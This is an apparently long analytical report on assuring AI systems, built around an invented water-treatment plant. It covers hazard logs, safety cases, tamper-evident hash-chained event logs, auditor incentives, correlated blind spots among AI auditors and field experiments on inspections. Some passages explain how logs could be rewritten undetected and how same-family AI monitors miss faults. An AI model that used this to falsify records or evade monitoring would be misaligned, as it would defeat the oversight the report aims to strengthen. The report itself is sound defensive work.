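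Even thousands of clean tests leave a wide range of possible failure rates. Eastmere's system makes a recommendation every ten minutes, or 52,560 a year. If the vendor runs 3,000 simulated cases and sees no dangerous advice, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or about 53 dangerous recommendations a year. To show with the same confidence that the system makes no more than one a year, the vendor would need nearly 158,000 clean tests under conditions like those at the plant. These figures assume that the cases are independent, but in practice a drifting sensor spoils many readings in a row.

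Some developers avoid annual frequencies. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes including a hazard log in an AI system's published description, uses the probability that a hazard occurs given an input, because the developer does not know where customers will use the system. A deployer could multiply that probability by its own number of inputs to estimate how often the hazard would occur, but the estimate would be reliable only if those inputs resembled the developer's tests.

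Others use scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a provider that rates each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and a factor for how hard it is to observe. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a rare but severe hazard (1 × 4 × 4) gets the same score of 16 as a common but minor one that is equally hard to observe (4 × 1 × 4). The score may help a team decide what to discuss first, but it is a poor basis for approving a system.

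An estimate can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change. A model that learned from normal river water may give worse advice after a flood, which engineers call drift. An annual review could find this months late, while a trigger based on the event log might find it within days. For example, an entry could be reopened when daytime operators reject twice as many recommendations as usual.

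### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. MOD wants the hazard log to be the main source for the safety case. At Eastmere, the top claim would be that the dosing system is acceptably safe at this treatment works. One supporting claim would be that staff have controlled the hazard in H-07. The evidence for that claim would include tests of the fixed band and calibration records for the second sensor. When H-07 reopens, the argument has a gap until the team closes the entry again.

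According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways also adopted them after disasters. Habli and his colleagues favour the method, but they acknowledge critics who point to a lack of robust evidence that it works as a way to regulate, and they say industries adopt it largely because it seems sensible. They also acknowledge that it can become a paperwork exercise, a danger that a review raised after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

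Using safety cases for the most capable AI models has drawn similar criticism. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs to confirm only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and that safety engineers keep evaluating a system until it goes out of service.

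They partly agree with the critics about current AI safety cases, many of which argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. They say an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. They also see a problem with calculating risk by multiplying severity by probability. If the worst outcome is the end of humanity, its severity is effectively infinite, so even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite. They suggest using the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test instead, which means judging whether further effort to reduce the risk is worthwhile.

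Their reply to Bowen and colleagues is convincing as an account of what the method requires. It is weaker against Greenblatt, because people who set out to prove that their own product is safe may reason badly even if they gather evidence throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They propose writing doubts into the argument as "defeaters", which someone must then refute or accept as residual risks. "Night-shift operators accept advice without reading it" would have been a good defeater at Eastmere.

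Outsiders can check whether a safety case is more than paperwork by looking at how often incidents and updates have reopened entries in its hazard log. If no entries have been reopened in three years of software updates, probably nobody is using the log.

### What an event log has to contain

An investigator who wants to reconstruct one of the dosing system's decisions needs at least these fields.

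| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 03:10:00, from a synchronised clock | Matching the entry to pump and alarm records |
| Identity | Dosing system; operator 14 | Knowing who or what acted |
| Model version | 4.1 | Finding the effects of an update |
| Input | Chlorine, flow and cloudiness readings | Running the decision again |
| Output | 2.9 mg of chlorine per litre | Comparing the advice with safe limits |
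| Confidence | 91% | Seeing whether the system signalled doubt |
| Human action | Accepted after 4 seconds | Judging whether the approval meant anything |
| Result | Controller refused; pump stayed at 1.2 mg per litre | Finding near misses |

The version field needs care when the model runs in a vendor's cloud, since the model that answers may not be the one the customer asked for. Kainan and Hershman's proposed format for AI agents has separate fields for the model requested and the model used, but makes both optional, which would be a mistake at a waterworks. The confidence field is easy to misread, because 91% can't be taken as the chance that a recommendation is right until someone has checked how often such recommendations are right.

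Even a complete entry doesn't guarantee that anyone can run the decision again. The vendor must have kept the old version of the model, and the model must give the same output for the same input, which many language models do not. The entry also doesn't show why the model produced 2.9.

A log also needs entries triggered by events, in addition to one every ten minutes. The triggers in the draft logging standard from ISO/IEC (2025) include software errors, unusual inputs, signs of drift and interventions by people. According to its introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". An operator should therefore expect to add fields during the first months and should record when it adds them, since earlier entries will lack them.

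Storage costs Eastmere almost nothing. At 2 kilobytes per entry, 52,560 entries take up about 105 megabytes a year. Keeping every reading from three sensors, once a second at 16 bytes each, would add 1.5 gigabytes. A system that watches a plant through cameras needs far more space, because a single video stream at 4 megabits per second produces nearly 16 terabytes a year. Its owner might keep only the minutes around each alarm, but would then lose the footage of any problem that raised no alarm.

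### How to make a changed entry show

Suppose a manager tries to hide the near miss at 03:10 by changing the recommended dose from 2.9 to 1.4. In an ordinary file, nobody could tell. A tamper-evident log prevents this with hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from data. Any change to the data should produce a different code. Real logs often use a method called SHA-256, but a toy version shows the idea.

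Each entry's toy hash comes from multiplying the previous entry's hash by 7, adding the dose in tenths of a milligram, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Time | Dose | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:00 | 1.2 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 03:10 | 2.9 | 7 × 12 + 29 = 113 | 13 |
| 03:20 | 1.3 | 7 × 13 + 13 = 104 | 04 |

If the manager changes only the dose at 03:10, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 12 + 14 = 98, but the log still has 13. If the manager also replaces 13 with 98, the mismatch appears in the next entry, where the hash should now be 99 but is still 04. A manager who controls the whole file can change that hash too, and the false log will then be consistent throughout.

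This is why the last step involves an outsider. If Eastmere had already sent the latest hash, 04, to its regulator, the regulator would notice that the rewritten log ends in 99. The regulator would also notice if someone had cut entries off the end, which checking the chain alone would miss because a shortened chain is still consistent. Eastmere can send the hash without disclosing the log, because the regulator has no practical way to work out the doses from it.

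With the toy hash, someone could easily find a second false entry that restored the original result. The method depends on this being infeasible in practice, as it is with SHA-256.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that works this way, with a checker that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. Nakrani (2026) measured a similar design in *AuditWeave*. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds and checking 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, so checking a year of Eastmere's recommendations would take less than a second. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the check detected every change. As Nakrani says, this result follows from the construction, so the trials tested whether the program was written correctly. They did not test an attacker rewriting the whole chain. Nakrani's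 design cannot yet detect that because it has no outside witness.

How often the witness receives a hash also matters. If Eastmere sends one each midnight, someone could rewrite up to a day's entries (144) before the next hash goes out. Sending one after every entry would cut the time available for rewriting to ten minutes.

The witness must also have no stake in the outcome. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this point about CloudTrail, Amazon's logging service for its cloud customers. CloudTrail's integrity checks require trust in Amazon, so they are no use in a dispute with Amazon. If Eastmere and its vendor might blame each other for an accident, neither should be the only witness to the log.

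Larger systems can arrange the hashes as a tree, which lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events took up only 3 kilobytes. Web browsers rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites, so the technique is well tested at scale, though mostly outside AI.

### Four grades of evidence

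*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence about AI agents from 0 to 3 according to who could have falsified it without detection.

| Grade | Evidence | At Eastmere | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system's own account | The system writes a monthly summary of its errors | The system itself, and anyone below |
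| 1 | Logs that the provider or operator controls | An ordinary database on the vendor's server | The vendor, the operator or the host |
| 2 | Signed, tamper-evident records with an outside witness | Chained entries, with hashes sent to the regulator | A vendor that invents an entry before recording it |
| 3 | Records from attested execution | A protected chip certifies which program produced the dose | Someone who compromises the chip or its maker's keys |

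In attested execution, a processor runs the program in a sealed area and signs a statement of which code ran there. This rules out a vendor running one model and recording the output of another. It does not show that the code behaved correctly, and at Eastmere the processor would sign a valid statement even though the code was using a false sensor reading.

The order of the grades is a deduction, since each mechanism detects everything the one below it does and more. Ghanem and Al-Bander have not measured how often people falsify logs at any grade. They note that the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but not tamper evidence, so a high-risk system can meet the Act's logging requirement with grade 1 logs.

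For most infrastructure, moving from grade 1 to grade 2 looks like the most worthwhile upgrade. It adds microseconds per entry and requires a regular message to an outsider, and it guards against tampering by the people with the strongest motive to change a log after an accident. Grade 3 needs special hardware and addresses a rarer kind of fraud.

### An intact record of the wrong thing

An intact record can still mislead if it covers only part of what was meant to be recorded. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with figures from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure and keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses, which it had observed 4,734 times in total. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the tool stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The hash of such a reading is correct,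 and an outsider could witness it, but it covers only the beginning of the page.

In the register, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between observations had the same length as before, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly all the changes. These measurements come from web pages and one company's tool, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are in AI logs.

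Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a statement of scope to every record an audit relies on. The statement covers whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. At Eastmere, it might specify that the log includes every recommendation but no periods of manual dosing. There should be 144 entries a day, so a day with 141 has a gap that needs an explanation, even if all 141 hashes match.

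Tamper evidence also can't make an entry true. A valid signature shows who produced a record and that it hasn't changed since, but Kainan and Hershman stress that it doesn't establish that the record is complete or that its claims are correct. If the software writes "operator reviewed" whenever someone clicks a button, the log will preserve that entry even when the operator clicked without looking.

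### What it costs to keep logs

Storage is often the smallest burden of logging. According to ISO/IEC's draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down. The delay hardly matters for a system that gives advice every ten minutes, but it could matter for a controller that must respond within milliseconds.

Privacy is a bigger problem. An entry that records an operator's identity and a four-second response time is useful to an auditor, but it is also surveillance of an employee. Operators who know their response times are logged might learn to wait 30 seconds before clicking, which would make the log look better without improving the decisions. Even records that nobody can read may reveal something through their length. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that in medical systems a long record may indicate an image or a lengthy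 clinical note, and proposes making all evidence records the same size.

Tamper evidence makes the conflict worse, because removing a person's name from an old entry breaks the chain just as a forgery would. One solution, which Nakrani's design supports, is to keep the sensitive document elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. The operator can later delete the document without breaking the chain, but auditors can then no longer read it. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend limiting tamper evidence to the records an audit will depend on.

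Keeping logs for a long time has similar trade-offs. Eastmere could store 20 years of recommendations in about 2 gigabytes, which could help it trace slow damage to pipes. But an intruder who obtained the file would learn how the plant responds to each reading and when operators pay least attention. One sensible compromise might be to keep the technical fields for decades under tight access control and remove the link to named operators after a year or two.

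Eastmere's vendor may refuse to include the model's intermediate calculations in the log because a competitor could learn from them. It could keep those records itself and give Eastmere their hashes, so that Eastmere could tell if the vendor altered the records after an accident. The vendor could still lose the records or refuse to hand them over, so the contract should state how long it must keep them and how soon after an incident an investigator may see them.

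## Models of auditor independence and the arguments over audit design

A complete, tamper-evident log is of little use unless its reader can recognise a fault and is willing to report it. An outside auditor should be better placed than insiders to do both, because the auditor did not build the system and has not committed to a launch date. But an auditor who wants the client's next contract may keep quiet, and one who relies on the client's tools and assumptions may never see the fault. Most reform proposals deal with the conflict of interest. Blind spots that auditors share with their clients get less attention, though they can make an honest audit nearly worthless.

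### What honesty costs the auditor

Suppose the vendor of Eastmere's dosing software hires an audit firm, which earns $40,000 a year in profit from the contract and expects to keep it for five more years. The auditor finds a serious fault. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, which would cost the firm $100,000 on average. If the firm stays silent, there is a 2% chance that the fault is discovered and costs it $2 million in damages and lost business, which averages out to $40,000. In this invented case, the firm would save an average of $60,000 by staying silent.

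Many auditors would report the fault anyway, and few of the others would think they were hiding it. Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards the client can be unconscious. An auditor might call a worrying test result a minor finding or decide it was out of scope. Brundage and colleagues also say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough because the auditor still wants to be hired again.

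Auditors of the most capable models also need the developer's permission to test the next model, so even a nonprofit that takes no fee can feel this pressure. The pressure is weaker for groups with other work. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a writer from Redwood, an AI safety research group, says losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

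The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations", and Connecticut may approve up to five such bodies in a pilot. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, which would create a conflict of interest.

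### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

In the example, reporting the fault becomes cheaper than staying silent if it raises the chance of losing the client by less than 20 percentage points, or if the chance of discovery exceeds 5%. Most of the proposed remedies are meant to change one of these two numbers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor's next job would then depend on the clearinghouse, which has no product to sell. The proposal's weakness is that a company expecting a bad report can stay out unless its customers, insurers or regulators insist that it join. The clearinghouse would also have to stop companies from rejecting the auditors it assigned, because companies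 could otherwise turn away the strict ones.

Brundage and colleagues list several sources of pooled fees other than voluntary contributions: compulsory levies on the industry, funds that a regulator administers, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They recommend none of these yet because there is little evidence on how well the options work, but they want to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

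AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that accepts a lenient audit may have to pay for an accident that follows, so it has a financial reason to want accurate audits. This would suit Eastmere fairly well, since an insurer can estimate the cost of an overdose in one town. It would work less well for the largest risks from frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues consider too uncertain to be a natural fit for insurance. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $50 million also has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond that amount.

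Cooling-off periods address a conflict that the example leaves out, an auditor's hope of a job with the client. Brundage and colleagues want them for moves in both directions between auditors and AI companies. Because experts are scarce, they would let a company's recent employees work on its audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, but not lead it. They would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, keep auditing separate from consulting, and limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15%, which may be impractical with so few large AI developers.

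The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, has published a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. The Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators working inside frontier companies should have no other significant business with them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a report. Brundage and several of his co-authors work for members of the Forum, so they have a stake in how strict the rules become.

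Accreditation can change the chance of discovery if somebody checks the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The new body could give a second auditor the same access, compare the two sets of findings, and fine a careless firm or withdraw its accreditation. Much of its board would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from capturing it. Accreditation that only tests an auditor's knowledge would not change the incentive to stay silent.

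The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what auditors examine. It warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, an auditor with no conflict of interest could certify that Eastmere's software predicts chlorine levels accurately without asking whether the night shift reads the software's advice.

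### When the auditor misses what insiders missed

Making auditors willing to report faults does not help them find faults. How much an audit adds depends on whether the auditor tends to miss the same faults as the insiders.

Let *a* be the probability that insiders miss a fault, *b* the probability that the auditor misses it, and *r* the correlation between the two misses. The probability that both miss it is

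ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

The first term is the probability that both the insiders and the auditor miss a fault if their misses are unrelated. The second is the covariance of their misses, which equals the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations. When each side misses 20% of faults, 4% escape both if r = 0 and 12% if r = 0.5. The client is paying for the auditor to catch faults that the insiders miss, and the last column of this table shows the share of those faults the auditor catches.

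| Auditor (insiders miss 20%) | Auditor's own miss rate | Correlation | Both miss | Caught among faults insiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated blind spots | 20% | 0 | 4% | 80% |
| Partly shared blind spots | 20% | 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| Identical blind spots | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| More skilled, partly shared | 10% | 0.5 | 8% | 60% |
| Less skilled, unrelated | 30% | 0 | 6% | 70% |

The less skilled auditor in the last row is more useful than the more skilled one above it. An auditor could be more useful still by looking where insiders do not, which would make the correlation negative. If the auditor and the insiders each missed 20% of faults, a correlation of −0.25 would mean that no fault escaped both.

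An auditor with no conflict of interest can still share the vendor's blind spots. If Eastmere's auditor repeats the vendor's tests, and those tests never simulate a drifting sensor, the auditor will miss the danger just as the vendor did. The auditor would probably learn more from spending a night in the control room than from running the same tests many more times.

Hiring more auditors may not help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling for the number of independent auditors that would be as informative as *n* correlated ones:

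n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten auditors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. With that correlation, no number of auditors would be equivalent to more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.44. The models were scoring text, so the correlation between auditors could be quite different.

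People working separately can also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The formula compares how much each group's average verdict would vary by chance. It does not give the probability that every auditor misses a fault, which depends on why their misses coincide. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. If the misses coincide because no auditor of this type can see certain faults, about 4.6% of faults would get past all nine auditors in a panel, and a tenth auditor would hardly help. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, only about 0.9% would get past all nine. Two auditors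 would both miss 4.9% of faults in either case, so researchers need panels of at least three to tell the two explanations apart.

### Grades of independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead grade an audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on each of three scales: the auditor's control, its technology and its evidence. The evidence scale is the one used for logs, which depends on who could falsify a record undetected. The other two scales are below.

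| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What its technology shares with the audited AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud |
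| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned components; fixed checks that others can repeat; separate data |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. If Eastmere hires an outside firm, the firm gets a 2 for control, but if the firm checks the dosing system with the same AI model and tools that the system uses, the whole audit gets a 0. A person who repeats a check by hand avoids this problem because they share none of the system's software.

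Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the detection rate of an ordinary internal audit under this scheme. A second AI agent from the same model family checks the first one, using the provider's logs, and a human team reports the findings. They assume that 90% of the auditing agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first agent. With a miss rate of 10%, the auditing agent then catches 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the agent catches, which gives a detection rate of 5.9%.

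The 5.9% comes from a model with assumed parameters, and nobody has measured such a rate in a real audit. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the two assumptions vary within limits that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider plausible. It applies to only two of their four types of fault. The audit detects no faults of the other two types, which include an operator rewriting the log, because they leave no trace in the provider's logs. The model leaves out false alarms and any testing the human team does itself.

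The comparisons between types of audit are more useful than the percentages. In the model, an outside firm that uses the client's own model family detects 8.9% of the type of fault it is worst at finding, even with tamper-evident logs. An internal team with different technology and stronger evidence detects 51.6%, or 30.6% under a more cautious assumption about the technology. Hiring an outsider may therefore achieve less than changing the tools, at least when AI does most of the checking. A buyer should ask for all three grades because the overall grade hides these differences.

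### Secrets, security and cost

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", to complement the work of internal teams. AI companies have good reasons to be careful about outsiders. An auditor's files on a waterworks could help an attacker as much as stolen logs would, and a leak at an AI developer could expose the model itself. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But auditors are only one kind of third party, and the number is weak evidence of the risk per audit.

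Banks and cloud companies face similar risks and still let outsiders review their security. Auditors can work on site, on computers that the company monitors, with each person seeing only part of the material. Homewood and colleagues add that a review may find security weaknesses the company didn't know about. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected hardware by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The hardware hides the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but so far it has been tried only on small systems. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. These answers seem sufficient for a plant like Eastmere, where an auditor can read the logs in a locked room and take away only the findings, but they are less reassuring for a frontier model because its theft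 could not be undone.

Cost is harder to dismiss. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of a frontier system could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. If Eastmere paid for a basic audit by itself, the audit would cost $1.50 to $3 per person supplied. If 50 utilities used the same software and shared the audit, each would pay $6,000 to $12,000, plus the cost of checking its own sensors and staff. But anything the auditor missed would go unnoticed at all 50. A utility with little money might do best to spend it on checking its own sensors and staff, because the vendor knows least about those.

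### Certificates without good standards

A certificate may do harm if the standard behind it is weak. Eastmere's managers, for example, might remove the fixed band from the controller because an auditor had declared the software safe. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to use, and that companies may learn to satisfy a measure without reducing the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

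Auditors learn partly by auditing, so waiting for mature standards would slow their learning. Brundage and colleagues would instead have auditors state in each report how much confidence it deserves, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks, accept much of what the company tells them and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the next, they spend months and rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Audits at the top two levels, which are meant to detect most or nearly all deception, are not yet feasible. Each certificate would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when they change.

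This would help an engineer who reads the whole report more than a customer who sees only the word "audited" in a brochure, so regulators might have to control how companies advertise low-level audits. The objection is strongest against laws that accept any certificate as a defence in court, because they give companies a reason to buy even a meaningless one.

### Internal auditors and public inspectors

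A good internal audit team might find more problems than an outside auditor. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe teams that report to the board, have wide access to sensitive information, and stay long enough to see whether the company fixes the problems they find. Employees may also be more candid with them. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), notes that pressure to open up to outsiders may discourage rigorous self-examination, but concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

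In the formula, internal auditors may have a lower miss rate but a higher correlation with the people they audit. The table's last two rows show that either effect can matter more, depending on the numbers. Insiders have the advantage when finding a fault takes months of access, while outsiders have it when the fault lies in an assumption that everyone at the company shares. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. That could combine the advantages of both if the specialists can report to the board without the head of audit editing their findings.

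Using public inspectors removes the commercial motive. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them in the United States. Government bodies tended to do more of the work where potential harm and uncertainty were high, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, and would leave many other audits to private firms under public oversight. They did not measure which regimes work best, so the arrangements governments have chosen may be poor ones.

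Government inspection has weaknesses too. Stein and colleagues think that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and AI companies can usually pay them more than a government can. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies more open to partisan influence, which is partly why it wants private auditors under a public clearinghouse. For infrastructure, training existing safety inspectors to examine AI may be the most practical option, since they already have the right to enter the plant and don't depend on it for business.

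### Predictions that experiments could test

If the fear of losing clients distorts reports, auditors assigned and paid by a third party should report more violations than equally qualified auditors hired by the client. More reported violations might only mean more false alarms, so their figures should also be closer to those of independent re-inspectors. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested such reforms as a package, so researchers would have to vary assignment, payment and re-inspection separately to find out which matters most.

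If auditors miss faults mainly because they see too little, more access should help even when the client still pays them. One study has varied auditors' access, data and computing power. Extra access should help less when the auditor's tools have the same blind spots as the system.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose testing for shared blind spots by planting known faults in AI agents and having other agents audit them. Auditors from the same model family as the audited agent should miss more of the faults that agent missed than auditors from other families do, even if both groups find as many faults overall. The test would also need systems with no planted faults, because an auditor that flagged every system would otherwise get a perfect score.

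The same method could compare internal and outside auditors at a plant like Eastmere. Researchers could introduce some faults that only someone with months of access would notice, such as an undocumented change to the controller. Other faults could depend on a mistaken belief that everyone on site shares, such as that operators read the advice before accepting it. Internal auditors should catch more of the first kind, and outside auditors more of the second.

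## Field and laboratory experiments on auditing

The best evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report comes from factories in western India. Researchers experimenting on AI audits have mostly studied instead how much an auditor can find with a given amount of access.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

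Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. For two years, they randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid from a central fund. The fee in the first year was a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

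Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked plants that were still under the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as above the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. The auditors seem to have made up figures that would pass without looking too good.

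These percentages for all pollutants together follow from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about a third as many violations as the engineers found, compared with 86% as many under the reformed one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the reformed one, so the result can't be explained by better auditors being drawn to the reformed system.

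About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of the difference. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and her colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

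The dirtiest plants reacted most, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest audits would probably have achieved less if the regulator had never acted on them.

The experiment cannot show which of the changes mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. The accuracy bonus may have made a difference, since reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, with no similar rise elsewhere, but nobody had randomised the timing. Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor whom the plant still chose could profit from a reputation for leniency even if the money came from a central fund.

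The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would assign AI auditors and collect the fees, but the Gujarat reform also included surprise rechecks. These are harder to arrange for AI because two competent auditors may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a fault at all, whereas an engineer can measure the same chimney again a week later.

### More inspections or better-aimed ones

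Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the regulator's own inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at some plants and chose at random where the extra visits went, but compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra, random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections of plants the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

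*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% relative to the uninspected workplaces. These estimates are imprecise, and the true reductions could be as small as 2% and 8%. There was no sign that inspected employers lost sales or jobs, or were more likely to close.

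Random selection matters here because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. Injuries would probably fall afterward even without an inspection, but the drop would be attributed to the inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies without random selection can be highly inaccurate even when they use matching or regression to make the groups comparable.

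The audit reform changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor, but not how often auditors visited. The second Gujarat experiment changed how often inspectors came, but not their incentives. The California study isolated the effect of being picked for an inspection.

That probably explains part of the difference in results. Most of the Gujarat plants had already been inspected in the year before the experiments, so one more inspection was not a big change, and a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from it. The problems may also differ, since an employer can fit a guard to a dangerous saw once, while a dye works has to pay to treat its waste water every day. Neither study tested these explanations.

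Only the California study measured harm to people. A sample of 818 workplaces was enough because injuries at work are common. A similar study of disasters at hazardous plants would need tens of thousands of plant-years of data.

For AI, the Gujarat results suggest that doubling the number of audits may achieve little if auditors keep the same incentives or visit the wrong sites. A regulator with a small budget might do better to send auditors where there are signs of trouble in event logs or near misses, and keep some random visits to catch problems the logs don't record.

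### Access, data and computing power

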